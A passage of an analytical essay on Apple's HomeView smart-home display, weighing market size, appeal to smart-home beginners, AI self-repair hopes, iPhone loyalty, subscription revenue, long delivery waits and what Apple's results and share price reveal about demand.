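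Existing Echo owners are the more realistic target, since many of them already buy other Apple products and can keep their Echos when they try HomeView. But they have the least need for it, because their Echos already answer questions and turn off the lights.

Even a big success would add little to Apple's revenue. The 2021 survey implied that very roughly 60 million American households had a smart speaker. At 24 new buyers for every 100 owners, Apple would sell about 14 million HomeViews, worth $4.3 billion at full price. That is less than 1% of Apple's $479 billion revenue in its 2026 financial year, and the sales would probably be spread over several years.

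### People who found the smart home too difficult

Wood told Fried that the new products could appeal to other customers, those who had resisted smart-home devices because they seemed difficult to set up and sometimes hard to use. Lovejoy's case for the Apple Home Collection is based on the same idea.

If Wood is right, many HomeView buyers should be new to the smart home. Some could be existing Apple customers, since about four in ten of those in CIRP's 2024 survey had no smart speaker. His explanation also fits the slow market, in which enthusiasts already own what they want and other people aren't buying.

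IDC (2024), a research firm that sells shipment data, instead attributed the slow market to the many households in countries such as the US that already had smart-home devices and took a long time to replace them. It expected worldwide shipments to grow by only 0.6% in 2024, to 892.3 million. It forecast growth of 4.4% for 2025, mainly from emerging markets. IDC's total includes televisions and cameras, so it is a weak guide to shipments of speakers alone.

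The two explanations lead to different expectations for HomeView. An easier product can bring in new buyers if difficulty has kept them away, but if most people who want these devices already have them, Apple mainly has to wait for their old Echos and Nest Hubs to wear out. Apple sells HomeView mostly in rich countries, where IDC's explanation applies best, although India is an exception.

Reviews offer some support for Wood. Horaczek and Tuohy both praised HomeView's simplicity, although AppleInsider called it a "shallow launch" in the title of its review. Gruber's family managed the setup but then saw little use for the device, which is a different problem from the one Wood described.

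IT之家's *苹果HomeView家庭中枢设备缺货，线上发货周期延长至8-10周* (2026) reported that early buyers had also found quite a few bugs, which Apple was fixing through updates. One update, version 27.2.2, contained only fixes, according to Schock. Bugs are normal in a new product, but the people Wood was talking about are the least likely to put up with them and may take the first failure as proof that they were right to stay away.

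HomeView is also easier to install than the lock or the thermostats. It needs a power socket and an iPhone, while a thermostat needs wiring and a lock has to fit the door. Apple hadn't yet opened orders for either when HomeView went on sale, so Wood's idea can't be properly tested until beginners can buy and install the whole range.

### Devices that repair themselves

Gagnon hoped AI would let devices repair themselves after setup. Fried similarly thought the smart home's biggest shortcoming was that owners had to become "amateur IT experts".

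A self-repairing home needs more than a good language model. Suppose a hallway light stops coming on at sunset. The lamp or the hub first has to report the fault to the assistant. The assistant then has to find the likely cause, such as a renamed room, an expired account or an unplugged lamp. Finally, it needs permission to change the setting, or it has to tell a person what to do. A language model is most useful for finding the cause, but it can't diagnose a fault that no device reports or plug a lamp back in.

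HomeView provides little evidence for Gagnon's hope so far, because Apple doesn't advertise Siri AI for troubleshooting. Google's one-tap repair for expired accounts is a modest start, though Gemini and Alexa+ have introduced new faults.

Other analysts expected Apple to use AI for personalisation. In March 2026, after Apple had postponed the display again, ABI Research's *Apple Delays Launch of Smart Home Display Again* described industry reports that the new Siri would power face recognition and personalised notifications on it. ABI took the delay as a sign of how important AI was to Apple's product strategy. HomeView did launch with face recognition, but that feature doesn't help users when a device such as a light stops working.

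Gagnon's comment is therefore best read as a view of where the industry could go. He called the possibility "really interesting" but didn't claim that HomeView could already do it. If a company achieves it, the benefit could be large, because reliability affects every owner every day, including those who never hold a conversation with their assistant.

### Keeping iPhone owners with Apple

Two days before the launch, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman wrote that HomeView essentially serves as "the Siri command center for an Apple-powered household" (quoted in Hackett's *HomeView*, 2026). This description puts existing Apple customers at the centre, but Gurman does not say here that HomeView's main effect will be to keep them.

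HomeView's dependence on the iPhone supports the idea that the display could help keep customers with Apple. But it can only do this for people who buy it, and few Apple customers own a HomePod.

It will also be difficult to tell whether HomeView keeps people with Apple. If 95% of HomeView owners chose another iPhone when they replaced their phone, compared with 90% of other iPhone owners, the display might have caused the difference, but people who spend $299 on an Apple kitchen screen were probably more loyal to begin with. A fair comparison would need iPhone owners who were equally attached to Apple before some of them bought a HomeView.

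Apple doesn't seem to have an urgent problem with its phone customers. Before HomeView went on sale, iPhone revenue rose 17.5% in the quarter that ended on 26 September, and Apple's finance chief called the year the iPhone's best in every region, according to figures and remarks that Tsai collected.

The case that HomeView helps Apple sell subscriptions is stronger. Snell thought Apple obviously sees iCloud+ as a new source of growth for its services business, whose revenue rose 9.8% in the same quarter. HomeView and the new cameras fit that strategy well. A household that takes the $9.99 plan to get AI descriptions from one camera pays Apple another $299 in about two and a half years.

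Households may be more likely to buy several cameras than several displays. IDC observed that people are often more willing to buy additional security cameras than another smart speaker. One screen may be enough for a kitchen, but a house could use cameras at the front door, the back door and perhaps the garage.

### Another screen or a smarter phone

All these arguments depend on people wanting a separate device. Fried ended by questioning whether they do, saying Apple still has to convince them that the home needs another screen or speaker, and "not just a smarter phone". iPhone owners have already paid for their phone and usually have it within reach, and with Siri AI it can set a timer, check the calendar and turn off the lights.

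TechRadar's *The whole point of Apple’s HomeView isn't replacing your iPhone* argues that the display lets people put the phone away. Picking up a phone to turn off a lamp often leads to ten minutes of reading messages. Apple makes a related argument on its product page, describing HomeView as a place for the whole household, "private for all".

Bhutani, for example, has a control panel in the passage between the bedrooms and thinks of it as a modern intercom that also shows the weather, the calendar and the front door. He had seen complaints that HomeView was little more than a large Apple Watch, but he preferred that to an iPad with every possible app on it.

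The reply is convincing for the things a household shares. A phone belongs to one person, whereas a guest or a young child can tap a light switch on a wall-mounted screen. But an Echo Show does this for much less money, so these shared functions do the least to justify HomeView's price. HomeView also gives access to each person's messages and appointments, but their phones already do that.

How much a household gains from HomeView depends a good deal on who lives there. Someone who lives alone with a new iPhone gets a nice clock, a good speaker and a place to see photos. A family in which everyone has a recent iPhone gains more, because each person can check their own schedule while cooking, although they have to keep their phone nearby.

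Sales figures give only limited support to the doubt about kitchen screens. If better phone assistants made the screens unnecessary, display sales should have kept falling in 2026, when the assistants improved greatly. Instead, sales recovered somewhat. New models and higher prices may explain the recovery, so the figures aren't conclusive, but they don't suggest that people have stopped wanting screens.

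### Delivery times since October

Long waits are the most visible sign of demand. Preorder deliveries had slipped to late November within two days of the announcement, according to Christoffel (2026), in *Apple TV 4K, HomeView pre-order ship times now delayed later in November*. Three days after sales began, Hardy (2026), in *Apple HomeView wait times stretch out into January*, reported that HomeView was hard to find even in shops. (His site, Cult of Mac, also earns commission on some purchases.)

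By 1 December, new HomeView orders in the US faced a wait of eight to ten weeks, according to a 9to5Mac check of Apple's online shop cited in TecStudio's *Apple HomeView enfrenta espera de até 10 semanas para entrega nos EUA* (2026). Orders placed that day were expected to arrive between late January and early February.

IT之家 concluded that Apple had apparently underestimated demand. Schock, citing heise online, attributed the same wait to supply, saying production of the counter version could not keep up. Both can be true, because the wait depends on both orders and output. A ten-week wait, for example, could result from 100,000 unfilled orders with output of 10,000 devices a week, or from a million orders with output of 100,000 a week.

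IT之家 reported that Apple could still ship the wall version within the week. Both versions have the same screen size and chip, so a general shortage of those parts seems unlikely to explain the longer wait for the speaker version. More probably, the speaker base is harder to make in quantity, or fewer people chose the wall version than Apple expected.

The waits show that more people ordered the counter version than Apple could supply at once. But the first buyers of any Apple product include many enthusiasts who would have ordered it whatever the reviews said. A long wait in February, after Apple has had time to increase production, would be a better sign of lasting demand.

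Shipment estimates would help because they quantify sales. Research firms sell these too. TechInsights' *Market Data* (2026) describes quarterly reports on the 30 largest makers of speakers and displays, including Apple. Counterpoint Research markets its forecast of Apple's sales to component suppliers and telecoms companies, according to Pathak's *Apple 360 Forecast Assumptions by Product Category Q2 2026*. A quarterly estimate that includes HomeView's first weeks can't be complete until 2027. Even then, it will count the units Apple shipped, which during a shortage mostly reflects how many the factories could make.

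### Apple's results, shares and discounts

Apple published its latest results on 2 November, before HomeView went on sale. Apple (2026) quoted Ternus, who included "a whole new generation of hardware for the home" in the company's holiday line-up. A chief executive would say this about any new product, and he mentioned three new iPhones first.

Apple's guidance for the holiday quarter also revealed little about HomeView. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Apple expected slower growth in services and lower profit margins because of memory costs. MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2026 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2026) also listed memory costs among the main topics, along with Siri AI and sales of the folding iPhone Duo.

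The next results will include only about six weeks of HomeView sales. Apple counts home products together with the Apple Watch and AirPods, in a category whose revenue fell 7.9% in the September quarter, so a small change in AirPods sales could hide HomeView's contribution. The shortage will distort the figures further, because a display ordered in December and delivered in February counts towards the following quarter.

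The share price is an even poorer guide, because Apple sells hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of phones and services, and HomeView is far too small to move the company's value noticeably in a day. Parekh reported that Apple's shares barely moved when it released the results, then fell after the company warned investors about services and margins.

The Amazon discount that iClarified reported in October is little evidence of weak demand, because it came four weeks before HomeView went on sale, when no shop could have had unsold stock to clear. Amazon may have accepted a smaller profit to attract orders that would otherwise have gone to Apple's own shop. A price cut by several shops in the spring, with the counter version back in stock, would be much more worrying for Apple.
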